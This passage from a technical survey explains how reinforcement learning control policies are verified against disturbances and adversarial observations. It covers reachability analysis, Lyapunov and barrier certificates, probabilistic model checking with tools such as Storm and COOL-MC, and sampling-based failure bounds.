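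Everett and colleagues tried a slower calculation with tighter bounds, but it made almost no difference for small errors. When ε was below 0.1, the two versions chose the same action in more than 99% of steps. In Pong they needed no bounds, because their attacker could only move the ball down by a few whole pixels. The agent ran the network on every possible ball position and took the action with the best worst case.

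### Mapping every unsafe input

A single counterexample shows that a policy can fail, but not how often or where. Enumeration methods compute the whole set of unsafe inputs,

Γ = { x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y }

In the small network at ε = 0.2, Γ is a triangle with corners at (0.3, 0), (0.4, 0) and (0.3, 0.033). It covers about 1% of the box, so 100 random tests would miss it about 35% of the time. Engineers can use such a map to collect more training data where the policy fails, or to decide where a shield should intervene.

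Enumerating the unsafe region exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult problem rather than finding one. Marzari and colleagues report that exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds (nearly 1 hour 46 minutes) for VCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance policy. Approximate methods found about 90% of the unsafe region far faster. The table gives the share of the unsafe region that each method found and its running time.

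| Policy | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin (aircraft formation) | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

PREMAP calculates bounds and had no error in any task. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe rely on sampling and had errors of up to 0.5%, presumably safe inputs that they marked as unsafe. On VCAS, most of the speedup came from leaving the map incomplete, which made PREMAP about 500 times faster than exact enumeration. Sampling, which gives up certainty, made the calculation another 20 to 43 times faster.

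A map that misses some unsafe inputs is fine for choosing new training data. Using it to decide when to turn on a shield would be dangerous, because the shield would stay off for about a tenth of VCAS's unsafe inputs and about a quarter of cart-pole's. A map used for a shield should instead err by including some safe inputs, as Corsi and colleagues' merged regions do.

### Why safe steps can lead to a crash

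A robot that drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. Suppose the safety rule forbids only actions that would cause a collision within the next tenth of a second. The robot can obey this rule and still drive at full speed until it is 0.2 metres from the wall, which is too close to stop.

Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state after many steps, because small errors can build up. For instance, a car whose steering is always within one degree of the correct angle can drift out of its lane if all the errors are to the left. Conversely, a policy that fails a check on single decisions may never cause an accident, because the verifier may have found an unsafe input that no run of the system ever produces.

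Both problems arise because the set X takes no account of how the system got there or what happens next. A proof about trajectories needs a description of the environment, usually a function f that gives the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), wₜ)

Here x is the state of the system and w is a disturbance, such as wind, with a known limit on its size. The proof covers the policy in its environment, but it holds for the real environment only as far as f describes it.

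### Following all trajectories at once

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible initial states and calculates a set that contains every possible next state under any disturbance within the bound. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets up to step T contains an unsafe state, no trajectory can become unsafe within T steps.

Suppose a cart is x metres from its target. At each step the policy moves it half of the way back, and wind shifts it by up to 0.1 metres:

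xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5xₜ + wₜ, with |wₜ| ≤ 0.1

If the cart starts within 1 metre of the target, it is within 0.6 metres after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three, and this bound approaches 0.2. A crude interval calculation ignores the connection between the cart's position and the policy's move. It combines any position between −1 and 1 with any move between −0.5 and 0.5, so its bound is 1.6 metres after one step, 2.5 after two and 3.85 after three. The calculated sets grow without limit even though the cart is stable.

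Bound propagation avoids this error because it tracks how π(x) depends on x. With a real policy, the bounds are still somewhat loose at each step, so the next step starts from a set that is already too large. The sets therefore tend to become less informative over long periods unless the verifier splits them, which takes more time.

The same calculation can include false observations. If the policy acts on x + e instead of x, the verifier treats e as another bounded unknown. If e can be up to 0.1 metres, the cart's limiting distance rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The result holds whether an attacker chooses the worst e at every step, waits for the best moment or learns from experience, provided that each false reading stays within the bound. Even Andam and colleagues' search with thousands of trained attackers could have missed the worst case. A reachability proof covers every attacker within the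 bound, but it needs a model of the environment, which such tests do not.

Constraint solvers can also handle several steps, by joining copies of the network. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) did this with the Marabou solver for Aurora, a policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They wanted to prove that Aurora always eventually raises its sending rate when network conditions stay excellent. An infinite run can't be checked directly, so they used k-induction. They used the solver to search for any k consecutive decisions, starting from any state, in which conditions are excellent and Aurora never raises the rate. If no such sequence exists, Aurora must raise its rate at least once in every k decisions while conditions stay excellent, however long the run.

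For excellent conditions, k = 2 was enough, and the proof took a few seconds. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate in poor conditions required k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. The solver allowed any measurements consistent with the stated conditions and required only that consecutive inputs agree on the history they share, so it did not need an accurate simulation of the internet.

Aurora violates a related requirement because it sometimes lowers its rate when conditions are excellent. Amir and colleagues therefore calculated a limit on how large that decrease can be, which is a weaker guarantee. When they trained several copies of Aurora to a similar average reward, the copies failed on different kinds of input, so a proof for one copy does not carry over to another.

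### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps, but a Lyapunov function can cover an unlimited number without following any trajectory. It assigns each state x a number V(x), similar to energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the policy always reduces V, the system must approach the target.

With a disturbance, V cannot always fall, since wind can push a cart that is exactly on target away from it. Li and colleagues' tutorial on α,β-CROWN therefore gives a condition that allows for a limited rise:

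V( f(x, π(x), w) ) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ψ(w)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1, ψ(w) is the most that the disturbance w can add to V, and ψ(w) never exceeds a limit ν. For every permitted w and every state in which V(x) is at most ρ, the condition must hold and the next state must stay inside the region that the verifier has checked. If ν / κ is at most ρ, a system that starts with V at or below ρ stays there forever, because the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν and ν is at most κρ.

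For the cart, V can be the distance |x|. The policy halves this distance at each step, so κ is 0.5, and the wind adds at most 0.1 metres, so ν / κ is 0.2. For any distance d of at least 0.2 metres, a cart that starts within d of the target stays within d. It may never reach the target, because a steady wind of 0.1 can hold it 0.2 metres away. Once the wind stops, five steps reduce the distance from 0.2 metres to about 6 millimetres. The condition covers both parts of resilience, since it limits how far the system strays during the disturbance and gives a rate of recovery afterwards. However, it measures both by the state, and being close to the target does not always mean a high return.

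For motion in continuous time, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, write the system as ẋ = f(x, π(x)) + G d. The dot marks a rate of change, d is a disturbance no larger than ε(x), and the matrix G determines which parts of the state it pushes. Their condition is

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x) G‖ ε(x) ≤ −ω(x), whenever ‖x‖ ≥ μ

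where ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. The first term is the effect of the policy on V, the second is the largest increase that any permitted disturbance could cause, and ω(x) is positive away from the target. V must therefore fall even in the worst case, except within a distance μ of the target. If the condition holds across the region of interest, the system eventually comes close to the target and remains close, at a distance that depends on μ and the shape of V. It may never settle exactly on the target.

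A barrier function h marks off the safe states instead. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on the edge and negative outside. Li and colleagues state the condition without a disturbance, as ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α h(x), with α a positive constant. Subtracting the worst push, as in Wei and colleagues' condition for V, gives

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) − ‖∇h(x) G‖ ε(x) ≥ −α h(x), wherever h(x) ≥ 0

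The system may approach the edge, but it must slow down as it gets closer. Suppose h is a robot's distance in metres from the edge of a platform, wind can add up to 0.1 metres per second to its speed, and α is 1. The robot may approach the edge at no more than h − 0.1 metres per second, which is 0.9 at a distance of 1 metre. At 0.1 metres it must stop, and any closer it must back away. Without subtracting 0.1 for the wind, the robot could stop on the edge and be blown off.

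Finding a suitable V or h is often the hardest part. Wei and colleagues train two neural networks together, one for V and one for the controller, and penalise violations of the condition at sampled states. Low penalties at these states don't guarantee that the condition holds between them, so a verifier must then check the whole region. To make this check easier, they limit how fast each network's output can change with its input. This gives tighter bounds on the network for V over each box, but restricts the range of functions the networks can represent. They tested the approach on six simulated systems, including cart-pole and a two-dimensional quadrotor model.

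Most verifiers accept only boxes as input regions, but the set where V(x) ≤ ρ is usually curved. Li and colleagues advise against requiring V to fall throughout the surrounding box, because that check is likely to fail even when V is a good certificate. The verifier should instead prove that every state in the box either lies outside the curved set or is one where V falls.

Wei and colleagues design the controller and its certificate to fit each other. It may be impossible to find a certificate V for a policy trained only for high return, even if the policy behaves well. As with loose bounds, failing to find one does not show that the policy is unsafe. As with a robust MDP, the guarantee holds only for disturbances within the assumed limit.

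### Limits of scale

Exact proofs take a lot of computation even for networks that are tiny by current standards. Aurora has a single hidden layer of 48 neurons, yet its five-step proof took hours. The proof joins five copies of the network, which gives 240 ReLUs and up to 2²⁴⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and a solver can examine only a minute fraction of them. Splitting the inputs doesn't solve the problem. Halving the range of each of 15 inputs produces 32,768 boxes, about as many as a graphics processor can handle at once, and an Atari policy with thousands of pixel inputs would need far more. Verifiers sometimes need very few splits when ε is small, or can split on the state of particular neurons instead, but the worst case remains exponential.

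Some methods are faster but support weaker claims. They estimate the probability of an unsafe action or trajectory, or use randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the inputs and derives a guarantee from many samples. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for proofs about trajectories, so it is hard to judge how quickly methods for such proofs are improving.

Policies with memory raise a further problem. A recurrent network carries a hidden state h from one step to the next, and its action depends on both h and the current observation o. The verifier has to determine whether any hidden state that the system could really reach leads to an unsafe action:

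Does some h ∈ H\* give f(h, o) ∈ Y?

H\* contains the hidden states that possible histories can produce, and nobody has a practical way to describe it exactly. If the verifier uses a larger, simpler set, it may report failures from hidden states the policy could never reach, such as a delivery robot crashing when its hidden state records turning both left and right at the same junction. Following the network through a fixed number of steps instead leaves longer histories unchecked. Earlier approaches reduced the network to a finite number of memory states or assumed that the environment was fully known, and the number of cases grew exponentially with the size of the memory or the length of the run.

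Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, choose actions from a long history of observations. Their attention mechanism is not piecewise linear, so dividing the problem into active and inactive ReLUs is not enough for an exact solution. α,β-CROWN can calculate bounds for these operations, but Marzari and colleagues list its guarantees for transformers as sound and not complete. They also don't consider it ready for transformer policies in reinforcement learning. The history can also vary in length, whereas most verifiers take a fixed number of inputs.

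The number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. For cooperating agents, Marzari and colleagues suggest a definition under which the team fails if any one agent can choose an unsafe action based on its own observations and memory. Engineers can then check each agent separately and in parallel. This works for requirements that each drone meets or breaks alone, such as "no drone flies below 2 metres", but not for "no two drones collide". Two drones may both choose to enter the same gap, which is unsafe only if both do it. Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough to show that the whole team is safe. Hostile agents make the problem harder still, because the proof must hold for every strategy an opponent could use.

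## Model checking a system together with its attacker and its defence

A reachability proof shows whether any disturbance within a limit can cause a failure. In many systems one can, because machines break down at random and floors are sometimes slippery, so engineers also need to know how probable a failure is. Probabilistic model checking computes that probability from a mathematical model of the whole system. The model can include an attack and a defence, so engineers can also measure how much harm the defence does when nobody attacks.

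### From a decision process to a Markov chain

An MDP leaves open which action the agent takes in each state. A fixed policy π settles this, and only chance remains:

P_π(s, s′) = P(s′ | s, π(s))

The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. It describes the policy and the environment together.

Suppose a robot must cross two rooms, A and B, to reach its charger, and its policy always drives forward. From A it gets to B with probability 0.9 and stays in A with probability 0.1. From B it reaches the charger with probability 0.8, slides back to A with probability 0.15 and hits a wall with probability 0.05. The probabilities of ever hitting the wall, starting from A or from B, satisfy

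p_A = 0.9 p_B + 0.1 p_A

p_B = 0.15 p_A + 0.05

The first equation makes p_A and p_B equal, and the second then gives 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. The answer is above 5% because the robot sometimes crosses B more than once.

Storm and PRISM are model checkers, programs that set up such equations and solve them numerically, sometimes for millions of states. Users usually write the model in a language also called PRISM. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, describes a PRISM model as a set of modules with variables and guarded commands. A guarded command gives a condition and the probabilities of what follows, such as "if the robot is in A and drives forward, it enters B with probability 0.9".

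*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that connects Storm to neural network policies. Starting from the initial state, it queries the policy for an action and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The tool uses only the network's outputs, so the number of layers and neurons does not limit it as it limits an exact solver.

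One test was the frozen lake, a standard exercise in which the agent crosses slippery ice to fetch a frisbee and moves as intended only a third of the time. The full model has 17 states and 152 transitions, and the chain for the trained policy has 14 states and 34 transitions. Under this policy, the agent falls into the water with probability 0.18. This value is exact apart from rounding, whereas an estimate from 100 test runs could be off by seven percentage points.

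The savings depend on how much of the environment the policy can avoid. For a taxi with limited fuel, the number of states fell from 8,576 to 252. In another task, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The policy ruled out none of the million possible arrangements of the agent and obstacles, but it cut the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Storm could then check the policy's chain on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, which had been too little for the full model. Building the chain took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than four. On a 12 × 12 grid, checking the chain failed too.

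### Writing the requirement

Users state requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Only a few of its operators matter here.

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a | a is true at the next step |
| F a | a is true at some point |
| F≤100 a | a is true at some point within 100 steps |
| G a | a is true at every step |
| a U b | b becomes true at some point, and a is true until then |
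| P≤0.01(F a) | The probability that a ever becomes true is at most 1% |

Strictly, PCTL only allows statements with a threshold, like the one in the last row. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains that Storm can also compute the probability itself. Researchers write the query for that probability as P(F collision).

A model checker can also compute Pmax and Pmin, the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve, from the MDP before a policy is fixed. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses these as a reference for judging policies. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.58 is close to optimal if Pmax is 0.6 but far from it if Pmax is 1.

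### One system in four settings

In earlier tests of denoisers, researchers usually measured how much return the system kept under attack. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, instead computed the probability of specific failures, for teams of cooperating agents. They did so for every combination of attack and denoiser. If o is an agent's true observation, δ the attack and D the denoiser, the agent's action is

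π(o) in the plain system

π(D(o)) with the denoiser only

π(δ(o)) with the attack only

π(D(δ(o))) with both

Each setting has its own Markov chain, because the attack or the denoiser may change the action in some states. Each agent has its own DQN policy, denoiser and attacker. A wrapper program gives every agent its observation and combines their choices into one joint action, so Storm can treat the team as a single policy. The attack is the gradient sign method, which here changes each feature by up to 0.1 at every step. The denoisers are networks trained on pairs of altered and true observations, and also on unaltered ones.

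The first of the three benchmarks is a small factory with two jobs and four machines. Each machine must carry out its operation in the right order, within a deadline and a budget. Energy prices vary, and each operation has a 10% chance of delay. Work stops if two machines take the same job at once, if one acts out of order, or if the time or money runs out. In the second benchmark, three trains must reach their stations without colliding, and a train breaks down for a step in 5% of cases.

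The third is the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle in computer science. Three agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs two forks to eat. The run ends in failure if two agents grab the same fork or an agent starves.

The table gives the probability of each event.

| Event | Plain | Denoiser only | Attack only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
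| Factory: jobs not finished | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Factory: two machines take one job | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Factory: wrong order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Factory: out of time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory: out of money | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Trains: not all arrive | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Trains: crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trains: delay | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
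| Trains: train 2 arrives before train 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Philosophers: failure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the factory, the attack barely changed the chance of finishing the jobs, but it made running out of money 25 times as likely. Measuring only finished jobs would have missed most of the harm. Similarly, the total reward may not show the order in which the trains arrive, but PCTL can express it directly as (train 1 has not arrived) U (train 2 arrives).

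With the factory and the trains, the denoisers removed all of the attack's measured effect and did no measurable harm. With the philosophers, the denoiser alone turned a team that never fails into one that always fails, which is the worst possible result. Gross and colleagues conclude that the denoisers did not decrease performance in most cases, and this is true of the other nine rows.

The philosophers fail with probability 1 under attack, with or without the denoiser, so a test under attack alone would have made the denoiser look useless rather than harmful. Only the setting with the denoiser and no attack shows that the denoiser itself ruins the team's performance.

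The philosophers' plain chain has seven states and seven transitions, so each state has a single successor and the team repeats one fixed routine. One wrong action can break the routine for good. Gross and colleagues trained this denoiser on seven states, presumably the same seven, and it still made a fatal mistake. A small average error in a denoiser's output therefore does not guarantee that the system will be safe.

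The attack in these experiments is weaker than it seems. The features are whole numbers, such as hunger levels and hours of work remaining. If the attack acts on them directly, as the formula suggests, changing a hunger level from 2 to 2.1 produces an impossible value, and rounding would restore the true value every time. Rounding would also leave true observations unchanged, so it would have protected the philosophers without affecting their normal behaviour. The attacker also computes its perturbation for the policy alone and ignores the denoiser. The "both" column is therefore exact for this attack but does not show how well the denoisers would work against an adaptive one.

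### How much the chain saves

The full factory model has 10.3 million states and about two billion transitions. When Gross and colleagues used Storm to calculate the highest possible chance of finishing the jobs, it ran out of memory after 22 minutes. They calculated the trained team's chance, 0.58, from a chain with only 11,629 states and 27,157 transitions, although the chain took 2 hours and 20 minutes to build and check. Without that maximum, there is no way to tell whether another policy could do much better than 0.58. The trains' model had only 217 states, so it could be checked in full. The highest possible chance of all trains arriving was 0.99, the same as the trained team achieved.

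With the philosophers, the number of agents limits the method. Checking the full model failed with 11 agents. The new method handled 18, but at 19 the model became too large to read in. With N agents there are 2ᴺ joint actions, and the program makes a call for each of them in every state, so 18 agents require 262,144 calls per state. Avoiding unreachable states does not reduce the number of calls per state.

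### When a denoiser lowers the risk

An engineer who has the failure probability in all four settings still needs to know how often attacks occur. Suppose a robot works in episodes of ten steps, and each step has the same chance p of a collision if none has happened yet. The chance of a collision during an episode is then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

| Setting | Chance per step | Chance per episode |
|---|---|---|
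| Plain | 0 | 0% |
| Denoiser only | 0.02 | 18% |
| Attack only | 0.30 | 97% |
| Both | 0.05 | 40% |

Under attack, the denoiser cuts the risk from 97% to 40%, which is impressive in isolation. But it adds 18 percentage points to every episode without an attack. If a fraction q of episodes are under attack, the overall risk is 0.97q without the denoiser and 0.18(1 − q) + 0.40q with it. The two are equal at

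q = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.97 − 0.40) ≈ 0.24

The denoiser lowers the risk only if more than about 24% of episodes are attacked. This break-even share is h / (h + b), where h is how much the denoiser raises the risk without an attack and b is how much it lowers the risk under attack.

The calculation has to use the risk over whole episodes. Using the risk per step in the same formula gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.25), or about 7%, which is far too favourable to the denoiser. Even a modest risk per step adds up over an episode, while the risk under attack cannot rise above 100%. In a 50-step episode with no attack, the denoiser causes a collision 64% of the time. Under attack, a collision is nearly certain without the denoiser and still 92% likely with it, so the break-even point rises to 89%.

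For the philosophers, the harm without an attack is 1 and the benefit under attack is 0, so the denoiser never helps. For the factory and the trains, that harm is zero to the precision Gross and colleagues report, so any chance of this attack justifies using the denoiser. The calculation counts every collision as equally bad. It also assumes that installing a denoiser does not change how often attacks happen, so it leaves out any benefit from deterring attackers.

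### Attacks aimed at one requirement

An attacker may want to cause a particular failure, such as a taxi picking up a passenger and never delivering them, rather than a low reward. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) design such attacks in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*. For each input feature, they build the chain with and without a gradient sign attack on that feature and compute how much the probability of the chosen failure changes. The attacker then falsifies the feature with the greatest effect.

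They also computed the worst case over every attack within the budget. If Δ(s) is the set of readings that an attacker could substitute in state s, the policy may take any action in

Ω(s) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ ∈ Δ(s) }

The attacker chooses among these actions, so the model is again an MDP rather than a Markov chain. Pmax gives the probability of failure under the best possible attack. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge reads 5 and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 2. The policy refuels at readings of 3 and 4 and drives on at 5, 6 and 7. Ω then contains "refuel" and "drive on", and the model checker works out which choice in each state maximises the probability of eventual failure.

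The table shows how much the probability of failure rises under each attack.

| Task and falsified feature | Failure | Worst case | Gradient attack, chosen feature | Gradient attack, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, "done" flag | Drives on forever with a passenger | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Taxi, fuel gauge | Runs out of fuel with a passenger | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Avoidance, obstacle position | Collides within 100 steps | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
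| Power grid, non-renewable supply | Blackout within 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Stock trading, selling price | Bankruptcy | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the avoidance and grid tasks, the attack on all features does slightly more harm than the worst case for a single feature. It can do so because it alters more of the observation. It has no effect on the other three failures. The taxi must pick someone up before it can run out of fuel with a passenger on board, and an attack that disrupts every decision prevents the pickup. An engineer who tested only with this attack would conclude that a false fuel gauge is harmless, although the right sequence of false readings strands the passenger every time.

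Each worst-case calculation took between 2 and 65 seconds but covered only one feature at a time. A whole-number feature that can shift by up to 2 has at most five possible readings. If all ten of the taxi's features could shift by 1, there would be up to 59,049 combinations of readings to try in every state.

Gross and colleagues then trained the taxi for another 5,000 episodes under the attack on the "done" flag. This attack no longer had any effect, but an attack on any other feature now changed the probability by 1, the maximum. The result comes from one policy in one small task, but it shows why engineers should recheck every feature after adding a defence.

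The same construction could include a denoiser D by replacing π(ŝ) with π(D(ŝ)). Model checking would then give the worst case over every attack on the defended system, including attacks designed to defeat the denoiser. The 2023 experiments with denoisers did not include this check. It would be practical for a single whole-number feature, since the program would only have to pass each possible reading through the denoiser before computing the policy's action.

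The same construction can model a disturbance, such as a poor sensor, as well as an attack. In *COOL-MC*, Gross and colleagues assume that the taxi's gauge can't distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10. The policy may then take any action it would take at one of these levels, and the model checker computes the best and worst cases.

### Policies that choose at random

PPO policies usually give each action a probability instead of choosing one outright. COOL-MC originally handled such policies by following only the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action that the policy might take:

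P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

In their example, the policy moves up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Moving up leads to state B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, while moving down leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore goes to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

The shortcut of assuming that the agent always takes its most probable action can give a completely wrong answer. In a simplified version of the Atari game Crazy Climber, the probability of ever being hit by a falling object was 0 under this assumption and 1 under the climber's real policy. Part of the reason may be that "ever" sets no time limit. If a rare action adds a risk of 0.1% per step, the climber will almost certainly be hit within 10,000 steps. A limit such as F≤100 (within 100 steps) is more informative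 for tasks with no natural end. In an avoidance task with that limit, the shortcut and the real policy both gave 0.84.

Including every action also makes the chain larger. In the avoidance task, the chain grew from 625 states to 15,625, and the time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. Storm built and checked the full MDP in two seconds because it did not have to query a neural network. The full MDP gives only the limits for all possible policies, but when it is small, engineers can compute those limits first. If even the worst policy meets the requirement, they do not need to check the trained one.

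### Opponents in the model

Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, extended the method to turn-based games. An extra variable records whose turn it is, and the program queries that player's policy for an action. Because only one agent acts at a time, the number of joint actions does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. Gross checked more than 100 agents in a simple gambling game, compared with 23 for the full model. The game is an easy case because the chain for 100 agents had only 100 states.

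A complete battle from the video game *Pokémon* was too large for the program to finish analysing within 24 hours, but it could handle endgames. When both fighters have 5 health points and no healing potions, the first agent wins with probability 0.34 and the second with probability 0.66. With 20 health points and one potion, the first agent uses its potion with probability 0.65.

Such results hold for one particular opponent. If an engineer fixes only the agent's policy, the model is an MDP in which the opponent makes the choices, and Pmax covers every strategy the opponent could use. When both sides still have choices, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rPATL, an extension of PCTL that can express what one group of players can achieve against the others. These calculations account for any winning strategy in the model, including one that a trained adversary might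 miss. For now, they require a game small enough to write out state by state, which excludes Go and simulated humanoids.

### Two defences against a moving adversary

A Markov chain can also be built from recorded runs, but its results are much less certain. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, trained an agent to cross a 6 × 6 grid while a moving adversary tried to collide with it. Both used Q-learning with a table of values, so the experiment involved no neural network. The agent lost one point per move, gained 100 at the goal and lost 100 in a collision. Each episode lasted at most 100 steps.

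An adversary that learned was more dangerous than one that patrolled a fixed route near the goal. After 2,000 episodes, the learning adversary collided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 40% and 20% for two patrols. Letting the agent observe the neighbouring cells reduced these rates to 41%, 7% and 0%.

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues then tried two defences against the learning adversary. The first adds a bonus to the reward, based either on the distance to the goal or on how often the agent has avoided collisions in a given cell. The second makes the agent take its second-best action whenever the best one would move it into the adversary. They built a chain from 100 further episodes and checked it with PRISM.

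| Defence | Collision rate in runs | Chance of reaching the goal within 100 steps | Chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for distance | 5% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bonus for avoiding collisions | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Second-best action | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Using the second-best action as a defence removed collisions by making the agent useless at its task. The agent scored about −100 per episode, the same as one that wanders for all 100 steps. This defence would have ranked first on collision rate alone, so a requirement to avoid failure should always come with a requirement to finish the task.

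The probabilities for the distance bonus are hard to reconcile with the runs. A collision ends the episode, so an agent that collides 5% of the time cannot be certain to reach the goal. The states of the chain are the agent's 36 possible positions, without the adversary's position, and collisions do not seem to end an episode in this model. The average score over training was about 23 points per episode. A successful episode scores at most 91 and a failed one about −100 or less, so if the total leaves out the bonus, the agent must have reached the goal in at least about 64% of episodes, compared with the 10% chance that PRISM gave.

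Nouwou Mindom and colleagues describe PRISM's results as formal guarantees, but these guarantees concern only the estimated chain. That chain merges situations in which the adversary is near with those in which it is far away, and its probabilities are rough estimates from 100 episodes. The researchers conclude that the agent was not safe in any of the four cases, and the collision rates and failures to reach the goal support this without any model checking.

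### Limits of the model

Even a chain built directly from a model is only as accurate as that model. Users write the PRISM version of the environment by hand, and Gross and colleagues note that COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between this version and the environment in which the policy trained. Small errors in the probabilities per step can produce larger errors in the risk per episode. In the ten-step example, if the true risk per step with both attack and denoiser is 0.07 instead of 0.05, the risk per episode is 52% instead of 40%.

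*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a model of intensive care. COOL-MC can compute a treatment policy's exact chance of success in that model, but model checking can't show whether real patients respond in the same way.

States and actions must also be discrete. Dividing each of cart-pole's four state variables into 100 intervals gives 100 million states, a hundred times as many as in the largest chain that could be checked without running out of time or memory in the tests on a 10 × 10 grid. The result would still describe only the discrete version, because two values in the same interval can lead to different outcomes. Proofs for continuous states avoid this problem, but they usually establish a worst case rather than a probability.

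The policy and the denoiser must use only the current observation. The denoisers in the 2023 experiments do, but the one Xiong and colleagues built uses a sequence of past observations. Checking that denoiser would require including its memory, which consists of continuous numbers, in the model's state.

Complicated requirements enlarge the model too. For requirements in linear temporal logic, the checker combines the model with a second state machine that tracks how much of the requirement the run has fulfilled. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combination can be exponentially larger than the original model.

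Finally, the model must include the right attack, because a chain with a gradient sign attack gives the exact risk from that attack only. For the taxi's fuel gauge, the computed risk was 0 under one attack and 1 under another. The worst-case calculation covers false readings of a single feature, but it doesn't cover an attacker who changes the motors, the map or the training data unless the model includes those changes.

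## Guarantees from sampling, and searching for failures

Simulated humanoids and policies that read camera images are too large for model checking. Engineers can still run such a system many times and count its failures to estimate the failure rate with a stated confidence. They can also use a program to search for conditions that make the system fail, which gives examples of failure but no rate.

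### What 3,000 runs without a failure show

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. For n runs without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n, so supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million runs takes about three million successful runs. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the environment, so it works for systems that no verifier can handle.

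The bound applies only to the distribution of disturbances that the testers sampled. Suppose a simulator draws wind speeds of up to 10 metres per second, and a drone always crashes in winds above 12. If 2% of real flights encounter winds that strong, the drone will crash on at least 2% of real flights, however many simulated runs it has passed. The bound also does not apply to attacks, because an attacker chooses disturbances instead of drawing them at random.

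Choosing a policy by its test results weakens the bound too. A policy that fails slightly more than 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 runs. If engineers test 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. They should retest the chosen policy on new runs.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar bound for the average return. With 10,000 runs and returns between 0 and 500, the true average lies within about 8 points of the measured average with 99% confidence.

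### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, extends these statistics to attacks. The system adds random noise to every observation before the policy reads it:

aₜ = π(sₜ + δₜ + Δₜ), with Δₜ ∼ N(0, σ²I)

Here δₜ is the attacker's change and Δₜ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise makes true and false observations hard to tell apart. If σ is 0.2 and an attacker shifts one reading by 0.1, the bell curves of the true and false readings overlap by 80%. The policy therefore can't behave very differently on false readings than on true ones.

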